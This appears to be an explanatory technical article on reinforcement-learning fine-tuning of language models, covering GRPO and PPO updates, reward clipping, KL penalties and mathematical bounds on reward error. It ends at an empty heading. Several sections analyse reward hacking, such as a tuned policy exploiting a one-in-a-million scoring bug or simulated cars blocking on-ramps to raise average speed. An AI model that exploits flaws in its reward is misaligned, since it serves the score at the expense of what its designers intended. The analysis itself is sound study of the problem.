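# Reward functions in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning: how reward quality limits the result and what clipping scores to [-1, 1] does

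## Background: how a score becomes a change in the model

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning adjusts an existing language model so that its responses earn higher scores from a reward function, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, it provides no answer to copy and only grades what the model writes. Several companies sell the method as a service. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes it for Gemini 3.5 Flash, AWS's *RFT* for Amazon's SageMaker platform, and OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* for o4-mini, on a platform that OpenAI has closed to new users and is winding down.

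Training adjusts the model to earn higher scores from the reward function. If a wrong answer gets a high score, training makes that answer more likely, so the quality of the reward function limits what tuning can achieve. A tuning service may also clip the scores, as Google's does by replacing any score above 1 with 1 and any score below -1 with -1. Both effects depend on how a score changes the model, and that calculation is short enough to do by hand.

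### One training step

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so running the same prompt twice usually gives two different responses. The distribution depends on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. Together, the token probabilities determine the probability π(y|x) of every possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called the policy.

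In each step, the training program samples several responses to each prompt in a batch and scores every response with the reward function. It converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far the score is above or below some baseline. It then changes the weights to make responses with positive advantages more probable and responses with negative advantages less probable. The next step samples new responses from the changed model.

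*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm described below, used about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampled 64 responses to each, and updated the weights once after each round of sampling. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest reward function checks whether the model's answer matches a stored reference answer. In an example from *REST Resource*, Google Cloud's reference for its tuning interface, the prompt tells the model to put its final answer between two tags. The scorer uses a text pattern to extract that answer and compares it with the stored one, such as "Yes". A match can earn 1.0 and anything else -1.0.

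The usual way to check a program is to run it. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, the designer can prepare ten unit tests, each pairing an unsorted list with its correct result, and give a score of 1 only to code that passes all ten. Google's service also accepts the customer's own Python function or a call to a scoring service that the customer hosts, so any procedure that outputs a number can supply the score.

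When a quality is hard to score with fixed rules, a second language model can act as judge. OpenAI gives the example of a model tuned to answer questions about a company's security policy. Half of the score comes from a string check on the verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review"). The other half comes from a judge model, which reads the policy, a reference answer and a grading scale, then rates the explanation from 0 to 1. On that scale, the vague explanation "All data is protected with encryption" rates 0.25. With the right verdict, the response would score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

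A reward model is also a neural network, but it is trained to score responses. It learns to give better responses higher scores, typically from comparisons between responses to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model of this kind, built from a 7-billion-parameter base model, even though a rule could have checked the final answers to its math problems.

Answer matchers, test suites and judges that assess correctness are all called verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, also groups them this way. The rest of the training step is the same wherever the score comes from.

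### The update

The weight update follows the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its most common form, which for a whole response reads

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and ∇ log π is the direction to move them to make response y more probable. The advantage A is a number. The weights move in that direction when A is positive and in the opposite direction when A is negative, and doubling A doubles the response's contribution to the update. The expectation 𝔼 averages over sampled responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same A multiplies every token's term, whether the token was good or bad.

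One could put the raw score in the place of A. The trouble is noise. If every response to some prompt scores between 0.8 and 1, raw scores push all of them up, and the better ones gain on the rest only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 separates them at once. It also leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1:

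$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Two baselines dominate practice. PPO, the algorithm of Schulman and colleagues, trains a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward and learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions. In the simplest case, with one score at the end of the response, the advantage is

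$$A = r - V(x)$$

where r is the score and V(x) the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.6, a response that scores 1 has an advantage of 0.4, and one that scores 0 has an advantage of -0.6. (Full PPO also estimates advantages token by token.) The critic is expensive: as *DeepSeekMath* points out, it is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to make predictions at every token although the score usually arrives only at the last.

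GRPO, group relative policy optimization, drops the critic and compares each response with the others to the same prompt. For a group of G responses with scores r₁ to r_G,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

where m is the mean of the group's scores and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around that mean. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, since an advantage here has no meaning apart from the response's peers. Strictly, the group mean does depend on the response, which is one of the members. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless: subtracting the group mean equals subtracting the mean of the other responses, times a constant (G-1)/G, which the learning rate absorbs.

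### Four responses worked by hand

Suppose the model answers one problem four times and the verifier returns 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Each score is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | -0.5 | -1 |
| 3 | 0 | -0.5 | -1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Let s₁ to s₄ be the four directions ∇ log π. Ignoring the limits on the update that come later, the step is their average weighted by the advantages, (s₁ - s₂ - s₃ + s₄)/4. This is half the difference between the mean direction of the two right responses and that of the two wrong ones.

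The factor of 0.5 equals the standard deviation of the scores, and Bay and Yearick prove that the two are always equal when scores are right-or-wrong. If k of G responses are right, both are √(k(G-k))/G. With scores of 1, 0, 0, 0, for example, the factor is 0.43, and the advantage is about 1.73 for the correct response and -0.58 for each wrong one.

Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by G-1 instead of G, which would change the advantages in the table to ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things GRPO's estimate depends on.

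Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed. Without that division, the multiplier would be the square of the standard deviation, which is 0.25 for the evenly split group and 0.19 for the group with one success. The group with one success would then have 75% of the evenly split group's weight, compared with 87% under GRPO. The division therefore shifts weight towards prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias. It also objects to dividing each response's contribution by its length, as GRPO does, because this shrinks the update for each token of a long response. The variant without either division is called Dr. GRPO.

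### When every score is the same

If all four responses fail, their scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0. Every difference from the mean is 0, and so is the standard deviation, so the formula would give 0/0. The version that Gupta and Joshi give adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages 0. The advantages are also 0 when all four responses score 1, or when all four score 0.7. In each case, the model has generated four responses to the prompt, but they contribute no reward gradient.

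All the attempts in a group often get the same score. If the model solves a prompt with probability p and its attempts are independent, the probability that all G attempts succeed or all fail is p^G + (1-p)^G. For a group of four, that is 12.5% when p is 0.5 and 66% when p is 0.1. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. They estimated that groups of four would tie on 59% of the problems and groups of eight on 44%. On about 11% of the problems, all 64 attempts had agreed, so by this estimate a group of any size would tie. These figures are for one fixed model, and as training makes more prompts easy, more groups tie because every attempt is correct.

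*DAPO* (2025), a training system built on GRPO, discards tied groups and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how much sampling a mixed group requires. At a success rate of 10%, the model needs about ten attempts on average to produce at least one success and one failure. At a success rate of zero, more sampling cannot produce a mixed group, so OpenAI warns customers that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way.

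The advantage is zero because the baseline is computed from the group's own scores. Under PPO, if four responses each scored 1 and the critic predicted 0.6 for each, each would still have an advantage of 0.4. The reward gradient under PPO shrinks to zero only as the critic learns to predict the score correctly.

### What the update leaves out

The update multiplies a direction by A, and the reward function affects it only through the score used to compute A. The formula does not include the reward function's source code, the judge's grading scale or the designer's reasons for choosing them. The model conditions on any instructions in the prompt when it writes a response, but the update does not compare the response with those instructions.

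Suppose a designer wants sound mathematical reasoning but, for convenience, checks only the final answer. In the group above, response 1 might reason correctly while response 4 makes two errors that cancel out. Both score 1 and have an advantage of 1, so the update reinforces the faulty steps of response 4 as strongly as the sound steps of response 1. Response 2 might also be right but end in "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". A strict string comparison would score it 0, and training would make a correct solution less probable. In both cases, the scored reward differs from the intended reward, which is the number that a perfect measurement of the designer's wishes would give, but only the scored reward affects the weights.

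The update is also unaffected by how the reward function would score responses the model did not sample. Two reward functions that agree on every sampled response lead to the same training, however much they disagree on other responses. A flaw in a reward function can therefore have no effect for hundreds of steps, until the policy first samples a response that the flaw causes to be scored wrongly.

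### Two kinds of clipping, and the KL penalty

Google's service applies one more operation to the score before using it. Its reference states the rule as code, which amounts to

$$\text{clip}(r) = \max(\min(r, 1), -1)$$

A score of 0.4 stays 0.4, a score of 3 becomes 1, and a score of -7 becomes -1. This is reward clipping.

PPO and GRPO contain a different operation with a confusingly similar name, ratio clipping. It concerns the ratio between a token's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that generated the response. Schulman and colleagues write this ratio as r, the letter that elsewhere in the same paper stands for the reward, which does not help. With ρ for the ratio, each token contributes

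$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

to the quantity that training maximises, with ε commonly 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.50 when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the probability passes 0.60, and if the advantage is negative, there is nothing more to gain below 0.40. The cap removes the incentive to go further. It does not hold the probability in place, since updates for other tokens can still carry it past the limit, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against reading it as a hard bound or a safety guarantee.

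Ratio clipping matters when the training program reuses the same responses for several updates. On the first update the ratio is exactly 1, so the limit has no effect. Schulman and colleagues tested ratio clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and -0.39 without any limit, where one very low task score pulled the average below zero. Reward clipping would not have fixed that poor performance. Ratio clipping does not limit extreme scores, so if reward clipping is on, a response scored 3 and a response scored 1 enter the advantage formula as equals at any value of ε.

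Most training set-ups also penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model at the start of tuning. This KL penalty measures the distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence and scales it by a coefficient β. PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it directly into the objective. The best policy for a given reward function depends partly on β.

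## What maximising the score produces, and how errors in it carry over

The best policy for a given reward function and β has an exact formula. Assuming training finds that policy, one can use the formula to calculate how an error in the scores changes the finished model, without training it.

### The best policy for a given score

When the reward function gives one score to each complete response, the quantity to maximise is simply the average score, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out. The KL penalty is then subtracted. For a single prompt x, the objective is

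$$U(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. It is large when the policy often writes responses that the reference model would rarely write.

An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper behind a popular way of tuning on preferences without a separate reward model, derives the policy that maximises this objective. Take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the results sum to 1:

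$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging turns this into an expression for the score, r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting that for r in the objective cancels the reference model's probabilities and leaves

$$U(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}$$

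The first term does not depend on π. The sum is the KL divergence of π from π_r, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical (Gibbs' inequality). So π_r is the one best policy, and any other policy has a lower objective value by β times its KL divergence from π_r.

The result is older than language-model tuning, and papers differ on whom to credit. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) cites Peters and Schaal (2007) and Go and colleagues (2023), while *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) cites Korbak and colleagues (2022). The proof assumes that π can be any distribution over responses. A network with a fixed number of weights can only approximate most of these distributions, and a real run may stop well before it reaches π_r, so π_r is best read as the distribution that training moves towards.

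Under this formula, if one response scores 1 higher than another, tuning multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(1/β). That factor is 2.7 when β is 1, about 22,000 when β is 0.1, and about 485 million when β is 0.05. Halving β squares the factor. If all scores lie between -1 and 1, the factor for any two responses cannot exceed exp(2/β).

### Which changes to the scores matter

The table gives the best policy for three responses that are equally likely under the reference model. It covers their original scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and several altered versions of those scores.

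| Scores | β | Probabilities under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| 7, 7.5, 8 (7 added) | 0.5 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| 0, 5, 10 (scores and β times 10) | 5 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| 0, 5, 10 (only scores times 10) | 0.5 | 0.0%, 0.0%, 100.0% |
| 0, 0.25, 1 (scores squared) | 0.5 | 10.0%, 16.4%, 73.6% |

Adding 7 to every score multiplies every exponential by the same number, and dividing by Z(x) cancels that number. The added constant can differ between prompts because each prompt has its own Z(x). *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows the same cancellation, in which subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt removes the term β log Z(x). A judge that scores history questions a little more generously than chemistry questions therefore does no harm, provided it raises the scores of all answers to the same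 question equally.

Multiplying the scores and β by the same number leaves r/β unchanged, but multiplying only the scores has the same effect as dividing β by that number. A designer who switches from a 0-to-1 scale to a 0-to-10 scale and keeps the old β therefore cuts the KL penalty to a tenth of its former strength. GRPO is an exception because it divides score differences by the group's standard deviation before the KL term enters. Multiplying every score by 10 therefore has no effect, but the division makes the penalty's effective strength vary from prompt to prompt.

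Squaring the three scores keeps their order but changes the best policy. The middle response drops from 24.5% to 16.4% because its gap from the top score grows from 0.5 to 0.75. The best policy therefore depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. At a fixed β, two reward functions can have the same best policy only if they differ by a constant for each prompt, because the expression for r in terms of π_r recovers the scores from the policy up to β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt.

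### When every score is nearly right

Let r* be the intended reward and r the scored reward, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε, for any response to any prompt. (This ε has nothing to do with the one in ratio clipping.) Write U* for the objective computed with the intended reward. An average of scores that are each off by at most ε is itself off by at most ε, and the KL term is the same in both objectives, so U and U* differ by at most ε for every policy. Then, with π_{r*} for the policy that is best for the intended reward,

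$$U^*(\pi_r) \;\ge\; U(\pi_r) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U(\pi_{r^*}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U^*(\pi_{r^*}) - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps each replace one objective with the other, which lowers the bound by ε. The middle step holds because π_r is the best policy for the scores actually used, so it does at least as well on them as π_{r*}. Tuning on the flawed scores therefore gives a policy at most 2ε below the maximum of the intended objective. If training ends η below the maximum for the flawed scores, the shortfall on the intended objective is at most 2ε + η.

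The limit of 2ε can be reached. Suppose answer A is worth 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and a judge with errors of up to 0.1 scores both at 0.5. Without a KL penalty, a policy that maximises the score can always answer B, which loses 0.2. A KL penalty reduces the loss in this example. If the reference model picks A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the tied scores leave the policy picking each answer half the time. Its objective, calculated with the correct values and including the penalty, is then 0.5. A policy tuned on the correct values would reach 0.543, so the loss is 0.043.

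Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt makes no difference, so one can measure ε after subtracting the constant that makes it smallest. A judge that overrates every answer by 0.3 therefore has an ε of 0. If it overrates some answers by 0.2 and scores the rest correctly, ε is 0.1, because subtracting 0.1 leaves errors of 0.1 in either direction.

The bound's weakness is that it depends on the largest error on any response. Suppose a verifier returns 0 or 1 and is right about every response except one wrong answer, which it accepts. Even after subtracting the best constant, ε is 0.5, so 2ε is 1, the entire range of the scores, and the bound rules out nothing. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, mention earlier work that assumes this kind of uniform limit on the error. They object that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the scored and intended rewards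 differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain situations.

### One bad response in a million

Designers can measure the reward function's average error on a sample of responses, usually from the reference model. That average can be tiny even when a single error determines what maximising the score produces.

Consider a prompt to which the reference model gives a bad response once in a million attempts. The reward function scores this response 1 and every other response 0. Someone who checked 10,000 of the reference model's responses would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. The formula gives its probability under the best policy as

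$$\frac{10^{-6}\, e^{1/\beta}}{10^{-6}\, e^{1/\beta} + 0.999999}$$

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Share of the bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | about 1 million | about 50% |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | 99.8% |

The reward function is the same in every row. At β = 0.1 the flaw is a minor problem, but at β = 0.05 almost all of the tuned model's outputs exploit it.

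The tipping point is the value of β at which the gain in score equals the KL penalty. A policy that always gives the bad response has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so it gains a score of 1 and incurs a penalty of 13.8β. The gain exceeds the penalty when β is below 1/13.8, or about 0.072. If the response were a thousand times rarer, the KL divergence would be 20.7 and the tipping point would fall only to 0.048. Because the penalty grows with the logarithm of a response's rarity, rarity does little to stop the policy from learning a bad response.

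In a traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the intended reward was short commutes, and the score was the average speed of all vehicles. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The tuned cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway moved freely while everyone behind them waited. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the ordinary driving data contained almost no sign of the flaw in the score. Reward models face the same difficulty because, as Pan and colleagues note, they have to extrapolate rather than interpolate as tuning moves the policy away from familiar text.

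### What average accuracy does guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that makes the role of rarity exact. It uses the correlation c between scored and intended reward on the reference model's responses, where 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect proportion. It also uses a different measure of distance from the reference model, the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y \mid x) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

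Write Δr for the rise in the average score from the reference model to the policy, Δr* for the rise in the average intended reward, and σ and σ* for the standard deviations of the two rewards on the reference model's responses. If c is positive, and the policy writes nothing that the reference model could never write, then

$$\frac{\Delta r^*}{\sigma^*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

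The proof is short. Shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference model's responses, and call the results z and z*. The part of the score that the intended reward does not account for is z - cz*. On the reference model's responses its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 + c² - 2c², or 1 - c². Its average under the tuned policy is therefore

$$\sum_y \big(\pi - \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\big(z - c z^*\big) \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}\,(z - c z^*)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_y \frac{(\pi - \pi_{\text{ref}})^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}} \;=\; \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}$$

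by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of its factors. The left side equals Δr/σ - cΔr*/σ*, and rearranging gives the bound.

The average accuracy of the scores affects the bound through c. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error of the scores on the reference model's responses is at most a fraction δ of the intended reward's variance, then c is at least 1 - δ. But the bound multiplies 1 - c² by the chi-squared divergence, which is 999,999 for a policy that always gives a response the reference model gives one time in a million.

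Suppose half of the reference model's responses are right and half are wrong, and the reward function correctly scores them 1 and 0, with one exception. A bug again affects one bad response in a million, giving it a score of 2 instead of 0. The correlation between scored and intended reward is still 0.999992.

| Policy | Right responses | Bad response | Average score | Average intended reward | χ² | Change in intended reward that the bound guarantees |
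|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Best at β = 0.1 | 95.8% | 4.2% | 1.04 | 0.96 | about 1,800 | at least +0.46 |
| Best at β = 0.05 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.001 | about 998,000 | no worse than -0.50 |

In both tuned cases, the actual change matches the guarantee to two decimal places, so a better proof could not tighten the guarantee. Training on a reward function that correlates almost perfectly with the intended reward nearly doubles the intended reward at one setting and eliminates it at the other.

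Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, meaning a small shortfall from the best attainable policy, but that no fixed level of error is low enough for every data distribution. The level depends on the distribution because a response with probability p contributes only p times its error to the average, so its error can be as large as the average divided by p. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, an average error of 10⁻⁸ keeps every single error to at most 0.01, and the 2ε bound applies. This guarantee is of little use for a language model, because a 100-token response whose tokens each had a probability of one half has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the average error would have to be even smaller to keep that response's error equally low.

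### Charging more for rare responses

Laidlaw and colleagues also use the bound to propose a different penalty. They maximise the average score minus λ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, with λ = σ√(1 - c²). In the example with the bug, λ is 0.002. Giving only right responses raises the average score by 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.002, while giving only the bad response raises it by 1.5 and incurs a penalty of 2. The best policy under this penalty gives the bad response nearly 600 times as often as the reference model does, but only about 0.06% of the time.

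Setting λ this way requires knowing c, which requires knowing the intended reward on a sample of responses. Even when c is known, a bound at or below zero does not show that tuning has failed. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

To test the idea on a language model, they treated a large reward model as the intended reward and tuned on a smaller one. The reference model started at 16.37 on the large model's scale. Tuning without a penalty lowered the median score of five runs to 9.16. At the best setting for each penalty, tuning with KL reached 16.81 and tuning with chi-squared reached 16.94. The difference between the two is smaller than the spread of the KL runs (0.27), so the experiment supports having a penalty far more strongly than it supports replacing KL. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*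 (2024) also argues for chi-squared and proves limits on the regret of a method that uses it.

The analysis so far treats a response as a single choice. When a model uses tools or holds a conversation, its actions also change what it sees next, and small changes in each action can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy whose individual doses stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They prove that a penalty on action probabilities alone cannot guarantee an improvement in such settings. The penalty has to apply to the distribution of situations the policy reaches.

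### When can two reward functions never conflict?

Both bounds allow some conflict between the scored and the intended reward and limit the damage. A stricter requirement is that no change of policy can raise the scored reward while lowering the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this requirement. It defines a pair of reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders, and as unhackable otherwise.

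Their main theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions where every state is reachable. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set. If two reward functions are unhackable on the full set, and neither gives every policy in it the same value, then they rank all its policies identically. A set is open if any sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of a policy in it gives another policy in the set. One example is the set of all policies that give every action some positive probability.

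For a single prompt, the reason is visible in a line of algebra. The average reward is a sum of probabilities times scores, so shifting a little probability from one response to another changes it by an amount proportional to the gap between their scores. If the gaps under one reward function are not all the same positive multiple of the gaps under the other, some combination of small shifts raises one average and lowers the other. The only way to avoid this is

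$$r(x,y) = a\, r^*(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

With several prompts, the scale factor a must be the same for all of them, or the two reward functions would imply different trade-offs between prompts. These changes of scale and shift are exactly the ones that leave the best policy unchanged when β is scaled by the same factor. A nonlinear change, such as squaring the scores, can change which policy is better even if it keeps the answers in the same order. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 0.6 and 1. Always giving the middle answer earns 0.6 on average, and tossing a coin between the other two earns 0.5. After squaring, the middle answer earns 0.36 and the coin toss still earns 0.5, so the coin toss becomes the better policy.

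Skalse and colleagues show that considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because both sets contain open sets. A score can be safe over a finite set of policies, however. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe. A score that counts only the attic is not, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. But if the robot may act at random, even the safe score fails, because it ranks cleaning the attic half the time above cleaning the kitchen every time, though the owner prefers the kitchen. A language model samples its tokens at random, so it is closer to the robot that acts at random.

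They prove that, for finite sets of policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of that proof. The original condition required only two policies that behave differently. This is not enough, because two reward functions that both distinguish those policies either rank them the same way, which makes the functions equivalent, or rank them in opposite ways, which makes them hackable. The corrected condition requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line.

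The theorem may not apply to a real model. A network's weights, even billions of them, are far fewer than the probabilities they determine, so the policies it can represent need not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite policy sets without an open subset admit useful unhackable pairs and others do not. Their definition is also very strict, as they concede. It counts a pair as hackable even if the conflict involves policies that training would never visit, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

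*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker requirement that is easier to meet. It proves that the repaired and intended rewards are unhackable on a set of just two policies, the reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward, so tuning cannot leave the policy worse than it started. Most designers would want at least this guarantee, but it doesn't establish how much the policy improves.

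### The sense in which the reward is a limit

Errors in the reward function limit how good a tuned model is guaranteed to be, although a particular run can turn out better. The earlier case of answers A and B shows why. Both score 0.5, and the judge's errors can be as large as 0.1. A might therefore be worth 0.6 and B 0.4, or the other way round, and the scores are the same in both cases. Leaving the KL penalty aside, a policy that answers A with probability q loses 0.2(1 - q) in the first case and 0.2q in the second, so for any q the larger loss is at least 0.1. If ε is the largest possible error in a score, no training method that uses only the scores can guarantee a loss below ε in every case, while perfect maximisation guarantees a loss of at most 2ε. Guaranteeing a loss below ε takes better scores or another source of information, such as a reference model that already prefers A.

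A run can still do better than this worst case. In the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the bad response 99.8% of the time. But every other response scores 0, so until a run samples the bad one, all its advantages are zero and the policy does not change. A run that samples 80,000 responses has about a 92% chance of never sampling the bad one and ending where it began. More sampling would only raise the chance of finding it and making the model worse. Stopping early can therefore help, and in measured runs the intended reward often rises for a while before it falls.

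The way a network generalises can also limit the harm from wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward. A policy that maximised these scores perfectly would have answered the flipped questions wrongly. But Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 test, close to the 75.85% it reached with correct rewards. It apparently learned the pattern that held for most questions rather than the exceptions.

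## Random scoring errors

If scoring errors are random, a short calculation explains much of why Qwen2.5-7B learned so well with the rewards flipped on 40% of its questions.

A scoring error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. An example is a verifier that reaches the correct verdict but sometimes flips it at random. Every kind of wrong answer is then equally likely to be accepted, so the policy can't learn to exploit the errors. Real verifiers rarely behave like this. A string matcher that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" will reject it every time. The random model is still a useful baseline because its effect on training has an exact formula.

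### How much of the signal survives

Let the intended reward r* be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Write FP for the false-positive rate, the chance that the verifier gives a wrong response a 1, and FN for the false-negative rate, the chance that it gives a right response a 0. A right response then scores 1 - FN on average and a wrong one scores FP. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, put both cases in one line:

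$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid r^*\,] = \text{FP} + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}$$

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the rate at which the verifier accepts right responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that decides by coin toss, and -1 for one that is always wrong.

The first term, FP, is the same for every response, so subtracting a baseline removes it and leaves J times the intended reward. The average update, before any division by the standard deviation, therefore points in the same direction as it would with perfect scores and is J times as long.

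Suppose a model answers a prompt 1,000 times and gets 250 right, and the verifier has a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate. It accepts 200 of the 250 right responses and 75 of the 750 wrong ones, so J is 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7. GRPO subtracts the mean score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. With perfect scores, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, and the advantages of right and wrong responses differ by 1/0.433 = 2.31. With the noisy scores, 27.5% of responses get a 1, the standard deviation is 0.447, and the average gap is 0.7/0.447 = 1.57, about 0.68 of the gap with perfect scores.

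*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, random errors multiply GRPO's average reward gradient by Jσ/σ̃, where σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the intended and noisy scores. This factor is also the correlation between the two scores on the policy's own responses. Even at a correlation of 0.68, random errors leave each right response with a higher average score than each wrong one. The reward function with one bug in the previous section had a correlation of 0.999992, but it scored one bad response above every right one.

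The factor changes as the model improves. For the same verifier:

| Responses that are right | Clean standard deviation | Noisy standard deviation | Update relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.433 | 0.447 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.300 | 0.444 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.099 | 0.405 | 0.17 |

Once the model is nearly always correct, clean scores hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the update. Noisy scores still vary because the verifier rejects a fifth of the correct responses. Their standard deviation therefore stays larger, which enlarges the update less, and the last few points of accuracy take much longer to gain.

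### Positive, zero and negative J

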